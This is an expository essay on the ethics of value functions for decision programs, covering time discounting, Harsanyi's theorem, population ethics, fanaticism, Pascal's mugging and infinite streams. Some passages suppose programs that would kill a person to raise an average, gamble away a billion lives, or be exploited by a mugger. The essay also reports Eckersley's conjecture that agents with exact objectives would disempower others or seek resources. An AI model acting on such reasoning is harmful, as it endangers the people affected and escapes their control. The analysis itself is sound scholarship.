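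The formula also implicitly assumes that everyone alive at the same time consumes the same amount, which matters a good deal for climate change. Suppose someone who consumes £40,000 a year now pays to protect someone who will consume £10,000 a year a century from now. With an η of 1, an extra pound is worth four times as much to the second person. Even if people in the future are richer on average, that is no reason to discount this benefit.

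### Whether the date itself matters

At a discount rate of 5% a year, a harm in 500 years counts for 1/1.05^500 as much as the same harm today. If a program applied this rate to deaths, one death now would count as much as about 39 billion deaths in 500 years, several times the world's present population. Most of Nordhaus's 5% comes from the expectation that people will be richer, which is no reason to think their deaths matter less. Discounting lives at the rate used for money is a mistake, and neither economist's theory requires it. But even Nordhaus's 1% rate of pure time preference makes one death now count as much as about 145 deaths in 500 years.

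Many economists and philosophers think the right rate of pure time preference is zero, because a headache is just as bad if it happens later. Greaves adds an argument about a woman named Sarah, who could live in this century or the next. Suppose, with invented numbers, that her wellbeing would be 50 in this century and 51 in the next, and that nobody else is affected. The later life is better for her, but an annual discount rate of 1% over 100 years reduces 51 to about 19, so the value function ranks the earlier life higher, even though it is worse for her.

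Discounting also gives odd results for the past. If the same formula applies to the past, a death 500 years ago counts as 145 times as bad as one today. If it applies only to the future, an agent can foresee regretting its choices. In Greaves's example, a man discounts future pleasure by 60% a day but counts past pleasure in full. On Monday he prefers one doughnut on Tuesday, worth 0.4, to two on Wednesday, worth 2 × 0.16 = 0.32. By Wednesday he counts both days equally and wishes he had chosen the two.

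Defenders of pure time preference reply that morality lets us favour people close to us, including people close to us in time. They also argue that a zero rate is too demanding. The economist Kenneth Arrow calculated that, on plausible assumptions, it would require people to save over two thirds of their income for descendants richer than themselves. Critics answer that we can value future wellbeing equally without having a duty to maximise the total. This is a good answer for most people, but an act utilitarian or a program that always maximises *V* can't use it. A higher η or faster technical progress would reduce the sacrifice required of them, but it might still be large.

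Stern's 0.1% is justified differently, as an allowance for the chance that humanity will die out before the benefits arrive. This is a probability, so it belongs in *P*(*o* | *a*) and not in the value function, and a program should change it if the act itself makes extinction more or less likely.

### The discount factor in planning programs

Programs that plan ahead usually contain a discount factor for mathematical rather than ethical reasons. If a program adds up value over an endless series of steps, the total may be infinite for every plan, so the program cannot identify the best one. Multiplying the value at step *t* by γ<sup>*t*</sup>, where γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1, keeps the sum finite. If no step is worth more than 1 and γ is 0.9, the total is never more than 10.

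Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, carry this device over into ethics. They want to measure how far an agent with limited computing power falls short of an ideal one, so they need a definition of the ideal. They call it "ground-truth moral value":

*M*\* = Σ γ^*t* × *U*(*s*(*t*)), added up from *t* = 0 onwards

*U*(*s*(*t*)) is the welfare in the state of the world at step *t*. The paper introduces γ with the words "Fix a discount factor", without giving a reason for having one. It also says it does not argue for any particular moral values, but this definition makes later welfare count for less as a matter of moral truth.

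In Kanwal and colleagues' worked example, γ is 0.9. A content moderator oversees a network of two extremists, two moderates and one user who connects them. It can sanction either the extremists alone or the extremists and the connecting user. Sanctioning the connecting user reduces polarisation at first, but causes resentment that later spreads through the network. A planner that looks only two steps ahead sanctions all three. Over the whole future, sanctioning the extremists alone scores −0.634 and sanctioning all three scores −0.955, so they conclude that the short-sighted planner chose wrongly.

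That verdict depends on γ. If γ is 0.7 and everything else stays the same, sanctioning the extremists alone scores about −0.37 and sanctioning all three scores about −0.29. The short-sighted planner would then have made the right choice, even though the resentment and the harm it does are the same as before.

A factor of 0.9 corresponds to a discount rate of about 11% per step, but the example does not specify how long a step lasts. If a step is a year, the rate is about twice Nordhaus's, and it applies to welfare itself. If a step is a day, harm a year from now has practically no weight. Designers can avoid the discount factor by counting welfare only up to a fixed date or by maximising average welfare per step. But the first option ignores everything after that date, and under the second, a century of misery at the start of an endless future does not change the average.

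## Adding wellbeing across people and populations

Stern and Nordhaus chose different discount rates, but both added up the wellbeing of everyone alive in each year, as Bentham did. Bentham never argued for adding in particular, as Greaves points out in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. The best argument for adding came in 1955 from John Harsanyi, the economist who proposed comparing two people by imagining oneself in each one's place.

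### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi considered a fixed group of people and every lottery over a set of outcomes. A lottery *p* gives each outcome *o* a probability *p*(*o*). His aggregation theorem has three premises:

- **Individual rationality.** For each person, the ranking of lotteries by how good they are for that person meets von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions.
- **Overall rationality.** The ranking of lotteries by how good they are overall meets the same conditions.
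- **Pareto.** If *p* is at least as good as *q* for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

The conclusion is that some set of positive weights *a*₁ to *a*ₙ gives the overall value of every lottery:

*V*(*p*) = Σ *p*(*o*) × (*a*₁*u*₁(*o*) + *a*₂*u*₂(*o*) + … + *a*ₙ*u*ₙ(*o*))

Here *u*₁ is the first person's von Neumann-Morgenstern utility, and so on. The additive form follows from the premises, even though none of them involves addition. By Pareto, two lotteries that are equally good for each person are equally good overall, so the overall value depends only on the list of people's expected utilities. An even chance of two outcomes has an overall value halfway between theirs and gives each person an expected utility halfway between their utilities in the two outcomes. Moving everyone halfway from one list to another therefore always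 moves the overall value halfway, and only a weighted sum (plus a constant, which doesn't affect the ranking) behaves like this.

Rules that favour equality break one of the premises. Suppose a judge adds up the square roots of people's utilities, which gives more weight to gains for the badly off. Ben and Carla can have a utility of 36 each, or toss a coin that gives the winner 100 and the loser 0. Each has an expected utility of 50 from the toss, so it is better for both. But the judge scores the safe option at √36 + √36 = 12 and the toss at √100 + √0 = 10, whoever wins, and so rejects the toss.

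The judge could instead take the roots of their expected utilities, which gives the toss √50 + √50, or about 14. Then a toss between two outcomes worth 10 each is worth more than either, which violates overall rationality. The economist Peter Diamond thought this was right, because when only one of two people can have something, tossing a coin for it is fairer than simply giving it to one of them. A utilitarian has to answer that fairness matters only through its effects, or else count unfair treatment as part of each person's wellbeing.

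### Whether the utilities measure wellbeing

The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that Harsanyi had not defended utilitarianism at all. The theorem does not show that his utilities measure wellbeing, and the two can differ when people are cautious about risk. Suppose the numbers in the coin example are levels of wellbeing, and each person's utility is the square root of their wellbeing. The toss then has an expected utility of 5 for each person and the safe option has 6, so the toss is worse for both. Adding utilities now means adding square roots of wellbeing, which is the judge's rule. The theorem therefore fits utilitarianism and one of its main rivals equally well until someone settles how utility and wellbeing are related. Weymark added that even the use of these utilities is arbitrary, because one could rescale them and get the same ranking from a more complicated formula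 (quoted in Fleurbaey and Mongin, 2015, *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*).

Fleurbaey and Mongin try to close the gap with more mathematics. They imagine an observer who ranks outcomes that involve no risk by the plain sum of wellbeing, as Bentham would, and assume that this ranking can be extended to lotteries while meeting Harsanyi's premises. They then prove that each person's utility must increase linearly with wellbeing, so anyone who accepts the premises has to rank outcomes by a weighted sum of wellbeing. The proof is sound, but the assumption excludes the case Sen had in mind, because no such extension exists if utility is the square root of wellbeing.

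Greaves thinks the objection has no content. She argues that before decision theory, nobody had settled what it means for one improvement in wellbeing to be twice as large as another, just as calling one cube "twice as big" as another is ambiguous between side length, surface area and volume. Harsanyi could therefore define the comparison in terms of gambles without replacing an established meaning. A hedonist can resist this, because ten days of a steady pleasure seem to contain twice as much of it as five, whatever gambles anyone would accept. Greaves's reply works better for people who have no unit of wellbeing independent of gambles.

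Neither reply shows that the weights are equal, as Greaves, Fleurbaey and Mongin all acknowledge. Equal weights require interpersonal comparisons, which the theorem does not provide.

Recent work has tested how much depends on the exact premises. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that small violations of Pareto still lead to a rule close to a weighted sum, and *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) studies people who cannot rank every pair of lotteries. *A Kernel-Clean Lean Mechanization of Classical Lottery in Action* (2026) uses the proof checker Lean to verify a related theorem on when a ranking of bundles can be written as a sum of functions, one for each part. If the parts are people, the sum could be the utilitarian one or the judge's sum of square roots, so this theorem does not determine which to use either.

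### Four rules compared

Suppose a policy determines how well off two people will be and whether a third will exist. The numbers are levels of lifetime wellbeing, where 0 means a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it.

| | Outcome A | Outcome B | Outcome C | Outcome D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 100 | 100 | 64 | 36 |
| Second person | 16 | 25 | 36 | 36 |
| Third person | does not exist | 4 | 25 | 36 |
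| Sum | 116 | **129** | 125 | 108 |
| Average | **58** | 43 | 41.7 | 36 |
| Priority (sum of square roots) | 14 | 17 | **19** | 18 |
| Maximin (lowest level) | 16 | 4 | 25 | **36** |

Each rule selects a different outcome. If the third person is certain to exist, A is impossible, and the average and the sum both select B.

The rules also need different information. To apply maximin, we need only identify the worst-off person in each outcome and compare those people's wellbeing. The priority rule needs a wellbeing scale with a true zero, even when the same people exist in every outcome. If we add 100 to everyone's score, the sum still ranks B above C and C above D, but the priority rule now ranks B above D, by 35.5 to 35.0. A designer who uses the priority rule to favour the badly off therefore has a harder measurement problem than a utilitarian does.

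John Rawls famously defended maximin by arguing that people who did not know their position in society would choose principles that protect the worst off. As *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) explains, Harsanyi used a similar thought experiment to conclude instead that such people would assume they had an equal chance of being anyone and maximise expected utility. In the table, someone with an equal chance of being each of the three people would expect 41.7 points in C and 36 in D. Choosing D guards against the worst position and lowers that expectation by 5.7 points. That may seem reasonable, but maximin would still choose D if the first person in C had a million points.

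### The repugnant conclusion

On the total view, a population of 2 trillion people at level 1, whose lives are barely worth living, is better than one of 10 billion people at level 100, who have excellent lives, because its total wellbeing is 2 trillion rather than 1 trillion. For any population of excellent lives, a large enough population of barely good lives has a greater total and is therefore better on this view. Derek Parfit drew attention to this implication in 1984 and called it the repugnant conclusion.

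Smaller numbers give the same result. *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions* (Sakamoto, 2025) compares 10 people at level 10 with 101 people at level 1, and the sum favours the 101. The sum can favour the larger population even when some of its members suffer. Three trillion people at level 1 and 10 billion in agony at −100 have a total wellbeing of 2 trillion, which is still more than the total for the 10 billion excellent lives.

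Giving priority to the worse off by summing the square roots of wellbeing makes the repugnant conclusion easier to reach. Under this rule, more than 100 billion lives at level 1 outweigh 10 billion lives at level 100, because the square root of 100 is only 10. Under the plain sum, it would take more than a trillion. The average and maximin both avoid the conclusion.

### The utility monster

Maximising the sum can also mean sacrificing many people to one. Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster" that gets far more wellbeing out of any resource than everyone else loses by giving it up. Suppose there are 110 meals to divide between the monster and Ben. Each meal adds 10 units of wellbeing for the monster and 1 for Ben, and neither ever gets full. The sum is greatest if the monster eats everything. Under the priority rule, the monster gets 100 meals and Ben gets 10, which puts them at levels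 1,000 and 10. Under maximin, the monster gets 10 meals and Ben gets 100, which puts both at level 100.

Utilitarians reply that no such creature exists, and that for ordinary people each meal does less good than the one before, so the sum usually favours sharing. This is a good reply for ordinary people, but it does not explain why the monster should get everything if it did exist. A program can also create a monster by mistake. Doubling Dev's scores was enough to change how he and Carla spent their evening, and if he scored everything ten times as high as she did, he would nearly always get his way. That would be a fault in the data, but a real monster's scores would be correct. Anyone who still objected to giving it everything would have to reject adding up wellbeing as the way to decide.

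### The average and negative views

A careless version of the average view counts only the people alive after the program acts. If three people have wellbeing levels of 10, 10 and 4, the average is 8, and it rises to 10 if the person at 4 dies. The program would therefore have a reason to kill her painlessly, even though her life is worth living. Averaging the lifetime wellbeing of everyone who ever lives fixes this, because she still counts after her death, and killing her lowers the average by making her life shorter and less good.

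Births are a problem for the careful version too. In Sakamoto's example, there are initially 10 people at level 10. Adding 100 people at level 1 lowers the average to 1.8, while adding one person at −1 lowers it only to 9. On the average view, it is therefore better to add someone whose life is bad for her than to add 100 people whose lives are good for them. The Swedish philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius named this the sadistic conclusion. The view also implies that a single person at level 101 is better than a trillion people at 100, and that the case for having a child can depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were.

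Another way to avoid the repugnant conclusion is to count only suffering. Karl Popper suggested in 1945 that public policy should aim at the least avoidable suffering rather than the greatest happiness. In 1958 R. N. Smart objected that a ruler who cared only about minimising suffering ought to use a weapon that could destroy humanity instantly and painlessly, because everyone who goes on living will suffer at some point, if only from a headache.

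Popper did not propose a complete theory and listed this aim alongside tolerance and resistance to tyranny. On a weaker view, suffering counts for more than happiness, say ten times as much, so extinction is better only if the future would contain more than a tenth as much suffering as happiness. The total view has a similar problem, since it implies that painlessly killing everyone would be right if the killer could replace humanity with enough happier beings.

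### Arrhenius's impossibility theorems

Each rule so far has an unwelcome implication when populations vary, and Arrhenius has proved that this is no accident. The computer scientist Peter Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, sets out the simplest of his theorems. It shows that no complete ranking of populations can meet these four conditions:

- **Quality.** Some perfectly equal population of excellent lives is at least as good as any population of lives barely worth living, however large.
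- **Dominance addition.** Making everyone better off while adding people whose lives are worth living does not make a population worse.
- **Inequality aversion.** Take some people at a high level, and choose any middle and low levels. If there are enough other people at the low level, it is at least as good for everyone to be at the middle level instead.
- **Egalitarian dominance.** If two populations are the same size, one is perfectly equal, and everyone in it is better off than everyone in the other, then it is better.

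Here is an example, with invented numbers, of how these conflict. Suppose population A, with 10 billion people at level 100, is the one that meets the quality condition, and lives at levels 1 to 3 are barely worth living.

1. Raise everyone in A to 101 and add 990 billion people at level 1. By dominance addition, the result, A+, is at least as good as A.
2. Now put all 1 trillion people at level 2. The total is the same as in A+, and the inequality has gone. By inequality aversion, this population, B, is at least as good as A+. (Someone who thinks 990 billion is not enough can start with more.)
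3. Raise all 1 trillion people to level 3. By egalitarian dominance, this population, Z, is better than B.
4. Z is therefore better than A. But everyone in Z has a life barely worth living, so the quality condition makes A at least as good as Z.

The total view and the priority rule violate the quality condition. The average view and maximin violate dominance addition, because going from A to A+ lowers average wellbeing from 100 to 2 and the lowest level from 100 to 1. Someone who counts only suffering has to reject egalitarian dominance, because nobody suffers in either B or Z.

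*The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* (Arrhenius, 2011) proves a theorem with weaker conditions, and accepting the repugnant conclusion is not enough to escape it. The theorem replaces quality with the requirement only that adding some number of excellent lives can be at least as good as adding some number of terrible lives together with any number of barely good ones. It replaces dominance addition with the requirement that there is some number of terrible lives that would never be better to add than good lives, however many good lives are added. The total view fails the first requirement, because on that view enough barely good lives make up for any amount of suffering.

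*Conditional normative reasoning as a fragment of HOL* (Parent and Benzmüller, 2023) encodes Parfit's mere addition paradox, a close relative of these arguments, in the proof assistant Isabelle. The paradox consists of three claims about populations like those above: A+ is at least as good as A, B is better than A+, and A is better than B. Isabelle's tools proved that these claims are inconsistent if betterness is transitive, and found a model in which all three are true if it is not. The claims are also consistent under acyclicity, a weaker condition that rules out only circles in which every step is an improvement, because the step from A to A+ need not be an improvement.

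Parent and Benzmüller present this as a less extreme solution than giving up transitivity entirely. It gives an answer when all three populations are available, because A is the only one that is not worse than another. But an agent choosing between two at a time could trade A for A+, since A+ is no worse, then A+ for B, and then B for A, ending where it began. The result also depends on the encoding. On one definition of "best", transitivity produces the contradiction only if there are finitely many possible worlds.

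### Accepting the conclusion or rejecting a condition

Some philosophers accept the repugnant conclusion. Torbjörn Tännsjö argues that most actual lives are not far above the level at which life stops being worth living, so the people in Z may live much as we do. Michael Huemer adds that our intuitions about very large numbers are unreliable. As Sakamoto notes, Zuber and others argued in a 2021 joint statement that avoiding the conclusion should not be the main aim of population ethics. The theorems give this some support, because they show that every alternative has its own drawback. But they do not show that accepting the repugnant conclusion is the least bad option, and anyone who accepts it must still deal with the version in which the barely good lives come with 10 billion people in agony.

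Others reject the idea behind dominance addition, that adding good lives never makes things worse. According to *An impossibility theorem in population axiology with weak ordering assumptions*, the economists Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson would rather give up this idea than accept the repugnant conclusion. They developed a critical-level view, which subtracts a fixed number from each person's wellbeing before adding. If the critical level is 5, 2 trillion lives at level 1 count as −8 trillion, so the 10 billion excellent lives come out far better. However, adding 100 people at level 4 counts as −100, while adding one person at −90 counts as −95, so the view ranks adding the person in agony as better.

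The encyclopedia entry *Repugnant Conclusion* (2013) mentions the possibility that some excellent lives contain more wellbeing than any number of barely good ones combined. This view requires rejecting inequality aversion, because no number of people raised from level 1 to level 2 could make up for the loss of lives at 101. But we can get from 101 to 2 in small steps, so at some step a slight loss to one person must matter more than lifting any number of others from a low level to just below hers. Arrhenius's 2011 theorem includes a condition about such slight losses that rules this out.

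Knutsson rejects a different assumption, that making happy people happier can compensate for someone else's suffering. Most of Arrhenius's theorems require this, and he considers it immoral. This is a serious objection to the 2011 theorem, but the four conditions above do not mention suffering.

Sakamoto shows that a ranking can avoid both the repugnant and the sadistic conclusions while treating everyone impartially, counting every individual gain as an improvement and never counting a transfer from the better off to the worse off as a change for the worse. His value function is the sum of two terms. The first rises with total wellbeing but can never exceed a fixed limit. The second is the geometric mean of everyone's wellbeing (for *n* people, the *n*th root of the product), which falls to zero if anyone is at or below zero. Suppose the limit of the first term is 1. Ten people at level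 2 then score more than 2, while a million people at level 1,000 and one person at level 0 score less than 1, because the one person at 0 reduces the second term to zero. Sakamoto proves that any ranking that avoids both conclusions and meets his other conditions has a similar problem. In some cases, no gains to everyone else, however large, can make up for adding a person at level 0.

### Eckersley's argument against exact objectives

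Most machine-learning systems pursue an objective that ranks every pair of outcomes, and the theorems show that any such ranking of populations violates a strong moral intuition. Eckersley concludes that systems making high-stakes decisions about human lives should not have exact objectives, and should instead leave some comparisons open or give each possible answer a probability.

Two results set a minimum on the uncertainty this requires. The four conditions form a circle: A is at least as good as Z, which is better than B, which is at least as good as A+, which is at least as good as A. If only one of these comparisons were left open, the other three would settle it by transitivity, so at least two must be open. If the uncertainty is expressed as probabilities, every complete ranking still gets at least one comparison wrong, so the four probabilities of error add up to at least 1, and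 at least one of them must be 1/4 or more. For a circle of *n* steps, at least one must be 1/*n* or more.

These results are correct, but they do not show that uncertain objectives avoid the problem, because every ranking the system gives some probability still violates a condition. Leaving comparisons open does not satisfy the conditions either, since Arrhenius's 2011 theorem and Sakamoto's both hold for incomplete rankings. Eckersley must also assume that leaving a moral comparison open is better than getting it wrong. That is plausible for a system that can stop and ask a human, as HERA does when its principles conflict, but less so when waiting is itself one of the options and may be the worst.

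The theorems might also matter little in practice. *Does climate change policy depend importantly on population ethics* considers whether, given the facts, all the rival views recommend the same climate policy. A designer could then use any of them. Eckersley answers that the same tensions arise on a small scale, for example when software allocates medical care that affects how long people live and whether they can have children. Sakamoto's example with 101 people supports this. How often the views disagree about the options a particular system has remains an empirical question.

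Eckersley also conjectures that powerful agents with exact, open-ended objectives will almost always try to disempower others, while agents with uncertain objectives will not unless the others threaten a wide range of objectives. The theorems support neither claim, because they are about which populations are better, not how agents behave. An agent unsure which of several goals is right may still seek resources that would help with all of them. One of Eckersley's suggestions for an undecided agent is to do research to break the tie, which could take a lot of resources.

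If an agent is uncertain which moral view is right, it can give each view a probability and maximise expected value across them, which again gives it an exact objective. Suppose a program gives the total view a probability of 1% and the average view 99%. It puts them on one scale by counting each point of average wellbeing as 10 billion units, so that both views give the same value to any population of 10 billion. Ten billion people at level 100 then score 1 trillion. A population of *N* people at level 1 scores 0.01 × *N* + 0.99 × 10 billion, which is greater once *N* passes about 99 trillion. The program therefore reaches the repugnant conclusion even though it gives the total view a probability of only 1%.

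## Very small probabilities and infinite outcomes

The 1% in that example could be one in a billion, and the barely good lives would still outweigh the alternative if there were enough of them. The same thing can happen with a single moral view and ordinary uncertainty about the facts. If values have no upper limit, an outcome with any probability above zero can decide a choice, provided it is good enough to make up for being unlikely.

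Suppose a program can either save a billion people for certain or take a gamble that has a 1 in 10^20 chance of creating 10^30 good lives and otherwise achieves nothing. If creating a good life counts as much as saving one, saving the billion has an expected value of 10^9 lives and the gamble has an expected value of 10^30 / 10^20 = 10^10. The program therefore gambles, and a billion people almost certainly die with nothing gained. In general, a probability *p* of value *V* outranks a certain value *v* whenever *V* is greater than *v* / *p*.

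Part of the problem is that the program's choice depends on a difference in probability that nobody can measure. If the chance were 1 in 10^22, the gamble would save only 10^8 lives in expectation, and the program would save the billion instead. The program's model of the world is also far more likely to be wrong than the gamble is to succeed at either probability. But most people would still reject the gamble even if the probabilities were known exactly.

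Changing the aggregation rule does not help much. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* points out that similar cases arise for the average view, the priority view and maximin, because none of them limits how good an outcome can be. On the average view, for example, a single blissful life, if long enough, could raise the average to any level.

### Pascal's mugging

Another agent can exploit this. In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) imagines a mugger who has forgotten his gun and asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet anyway. The mugger promises to return the next day with ten times its contents, and later raises the offer to 2,000 times. Pascal refuses because he thinks the mugger is much less likely to deliver the larger sum.

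The mugger then claims to have magical powers that let him provide any finite amount of happiness. Pascal puts the probability that the mugger has these powers and would keep a promise of any size at 1 in 10 quadrillion (10^16). Pascal values his wallet at one happy day, and the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion (10^18) extra happy days in exchange for it. The expected gain is 10^18 / 10^16 = 100 days, less the one he gives up, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

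Anyone who could send messages to a program whose value function has no upper limit might try the same trick, and would only have to promise a large enough reward. Pascal's first refusal suggests a defence. If the probability of receiving *n* days is always below 1/*n*, the expected value of any promise is less than one day. Pascal loses because he assigns the same probability to every promise, whatever its size. A designer could make the program's probabilities shrink in this way, but would need some reason to think they were accurate.

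This defence is weaker if the mugger does not choose the size of the prize. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger asks for a pint in a pub and appeals to plausible facts about the long-term future and the tiny chance that an everyday act will affect it. Russell (2022), in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, continues Bostrom's story with a friend who advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his own expected utilities. But Pascal could be mistaken in either direction, and if value has no upper limit, a small chance that he has greatly underestimated the prize makes the offer look better.

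### The devil's tickets

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show that every way of avoiding such gambles has unwelcome consequences. They imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with a probability of 0.999^2, and so on. Each exchange multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by only 0.1%, so each looks like an excellent deal. After 50,000 exchanges, the ticket would give 10^50,000 years but has less than a 1 in 10^21 chance of working, and the person dies that night.

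A theory can respond in three ways:

- **Recklessness.** For any certain payoff, however good, and any probability, however small, that probability of some larger finite payoff is better.
- **Timidity.** At some point, no increase in the payoff, however large, can make up for a slight fall in its probability.
- **Non-transitivity.** Each ticket is better than the one before, but the last is not better than the first.

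These three options are the only ones. If a larger payoff can always make up for a slight fall in probability, a finite number of such steps leads from certainty to any probability above zero. Transitivity then makes the last ticket better than the first.

Maximising expected value is reckless if value has no upper limit and timid if it has one. Beckstead and Thomas find both implausible for many kinds of goods, but they are not inclined to give up transitivity either. They also argue that an agent that maximises expected utility under moral uncertainty must be reckless if it gives recklessness any credence. The program that gave 1% credence to the total view had this problem.

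### Wilkinson's defence of recklessness

Wilkinson accepts recklessness, which he calls fanaticism. He first argues that we should put little trust in our intuitions about small probabilities. In one study he cites, many people considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk.

One of his arguments is that multiplying everything at stake by the same number should not change which option is better. Suppose a timid program would give up saving one person for a 1 in 10^20 chance of a good enough outcome, but would not give up saving a billion people for the same chance of any outcome, however good. If we multiply both options in the first choice by a billion, the program reverses its verdict.

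The program could avoid this by refusing to give up even the smallest benefit for a 1 in 10^20 chance of a greater one. But then, for some two probabilities between 1 in 10^20 and certainty, as close together as we like, it would have to judge, absurdly, that no benefit at the lower probability, however vast, is better than a trivial benefit at the higher one.

Someone who thinks value has an upper limit can reject the premise, since they don't think a billion lives are a billion times as valuable as one. An act utilitarian can't reject it, because under act utilitarianism every life of the same quality adds the same amount of value.

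Wilkinson's other main argument concerns events that the agent cannot affect. An act utilitarian program values whole histories, including the wellbeing of people in the ancient Indus Valley. If it is uncertain enough about that wellbeing, then for every level of total value, the gamble can give a greater chance of exceeding that level than the safe act does. Even a timid program should then prefer the gamble. Yet it may be able to deduce that it would lose this preference if it studied the Indus Valley and learned the true figure, whatever that figure was.

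This requires extraordinary uncertainty. Wilkinson's proof uses a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails, and guarantees the result if the curve's scale is at least *v* / *p*. In the case of the billion people, that is 10^29 lives, so the program would have to think it as likely as not that its central estimate was wrong by more than that. Nobody should be so unsure about the Indus Valley, but someone might be about the whole universe. The argument reveals an inconsistency in some timid theories, but it is unclear how often this would affect a decision.

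### Capping value

The simplest timid design puts an upper limit on the value function. Suppose *n* is the number of good lives ever lived, and the value of the world is *n* / (*n* + 10 billion), which never reaches 1. If there are no other lives to count, saving a billion people is worth about 0.09. A 1 in 10^20 chance of 10^30 lives is worth less than 1/10^20, so the program saves the billion.

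However, the value of helping people now depends on what has happened elsewhere. If 10 trillion good lives have already been lived in distant galaxies, saving the same billion people adds only about 0.0000001. Beckstead and Thomas object that distant events should not make so much difference to the importance of helping people here.

A cap can also lead to choosing long shots. In an example adapted from Beckstead and Thomas, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the evidence for those 10 trillion lives is wrong and none of them existed. One policy saves a billion people if the evidence is right, and the other saves 10 million if it is wrong. The first has an expected value of about 0.0000001. The second has a 0.001 chance of adding about 0.001, so its expected value is about 0.000001. That is ten times as much, although the second policy helps a hundredth as many people and will almost certainly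 help nobody.

A lower limit on the value of outcomes is even harder to defend. An extra year of misery seems to matter no less when there has already been a great deal of it, but a program would give almost no weight to preventing more once the value was near the limit.

### Ignoring small probabilities

A designer could instead tell the program to treat any probability below some threshold, say 1 in 100,000, as zero. The result then depends on how finely the program divides the outcomes. "Ten more years of happy life" may have a probability of 1/2, but every detailed way of living those years has a probability below the threshold. A program that lists these ways separately would ignore them all.

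Beckstead and Thomas describe a better version, which ignores only the best and worst extremes of each act's possible results, except to break ties. This avoids the problem of description, but not that of the threshold. Creating 10^80 lives with a probability just below the threshold is no better than creating one life with a probability just above it. The program would still give up any certain benefit for a 1.1 in 100,000 chance of a large enough one.

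Ignoring probabilities below a threshold is dangerous for a machine that makes many decisions. If each of a million decisions carries a 1 in 200,000 risk of killing someone, and that risk is below the threshold, the program ignores it each time and about five people die. Applying the threshold to the whole policy would prevent this, but the designer then has to specify which decisions belong to one policy.

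### Infinite expected values

Recklessness causes problems even when nobody is trying to exploit it. The St Petersburg gamble gives a 1/2 chance of 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected value, which is therefore infinite. Whatever the gamble pays, the program would swap its winnings for another go. The "Petrograd" gamble always pays one unit more than St Petersburg, so it is plainly better, but the program cannot rank it higher because both have infinite expected value. Beckstead and Thomas prove that every reckless theory, whether or not it uses expected value, must violate one of two very plausible principles about when one gamble is better than another.

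An outcome can also be infinitely good in itself. In Wilkinson's example, a donor has $2,000, which would save one life if spent on bed nets. The money could instead fund research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. The research has a minute chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible, so its expected value is infinite. The size of the chance makes no difference, since a 90% chance of infinite value has the same expected value as a 1 in 10^100 chance.

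If the universe already contains infinitely many good lives, adding one more or taking away a billion leaves the total infinite. An act utilitarian who compares totals must then say that saving a billion people is no better than doing nothing, even when the consequences are certain. A discount rate can keep the total finite, but only by giving less weight to later people.

### The overtaking criterion

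One remedy is to compare running totals. Call an infinite list of wellbeing levels, one for each generation, a stream. The overtaking criterion ranks stream *x* above stream *y* if, from some generation onwards, the running total of *x* stays ahead by at least some fixed amount:

lim inf Σ (*x*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ) > 0

If an act gives the first generation 1 extra unit and changes nothing else, the new stream is 1 ahead forever, so it is better. The criterion therefore handles many ordinary choices in an infinite world. It fails when the lead keeps changing hands:

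| Generation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stream *x* | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | … |
| Stream *y* | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | … |
| Lead of *x* so far | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | … |

Neither stream stays ahead, so the criterion ranks neither above the other. Zame (2007) notes in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?* that the criterion leaves most pairs of streams unranked. If we pick every generation's level at random, the lead will almost certainly keep switching between the two streams forever.

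The criterion also requires people to come in an order. Time provides one for generations, but not for infinitely many people who are alive at once. Suppose an act helps infinitely many of them by 1 unit each and harms infinitely many others by 1 unit each. The act comes out ahead if we list two winners for every loser and behind if we list two losers for every winner, even though both lists eventually include everyone.

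### Rankings that nobody can write down

The economist Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that some complete and transitive rankings of infinite streams satisfy Pareto and treat generations equally. Pareto means that a stream is better than another if it is better for some generation and worse for none. Equal treatment means that swapping the wellbeing levels of any two generations leaves the stream exactly as good.

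Svensson's proof starts from an incomplete ranking. It places *x* above *y* only if, after some reordering of finitely many generations, *x* is at least as good for every generation and better for at least one. A general theorem guarantees that some complete ranking extends this one. That theorem relies on the Axiom of Choice, the assumption that one member can be picked from each set in any collection of non-empty sets, even if no rule determines the picks. The proof therefore shows that a complete ranking exists without describing one.

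Zame showed that this gap is unavoidable. He considered streams with levels between 0 and 1 and a weaker Pareto condition, which applies only when every generation is better off. He proved that the usual axioms of set theory do not imply that such a ranking exists if the Axiom of Choice is replaced with a weaker axiom that is sufficient for almost all of economics and classical analysis. Even with the Axiom of Choice, no formula can be proved to define such a ranking.

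Lauwers (2010) reached a similar conclusion in *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set*, showing that any such ranking implies the existence of a non-Ramsey set, a mathematical object that also depends on the Axiom of Choice. A ranking that meets the equal-treatment and Pareto conditions is therefore either incomplete or impossible to describe explicitly. *Social welfare relations and irregular sets* (2020) proves that these rankings need more of the Axiom of Choice than non-Ramsey sets do.

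Zame also argued that every such ranking must treat almost all pairs of streams as equally good. Greinecker and Nielsen's correction to *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?* gives a counterexample but confirms his other results.

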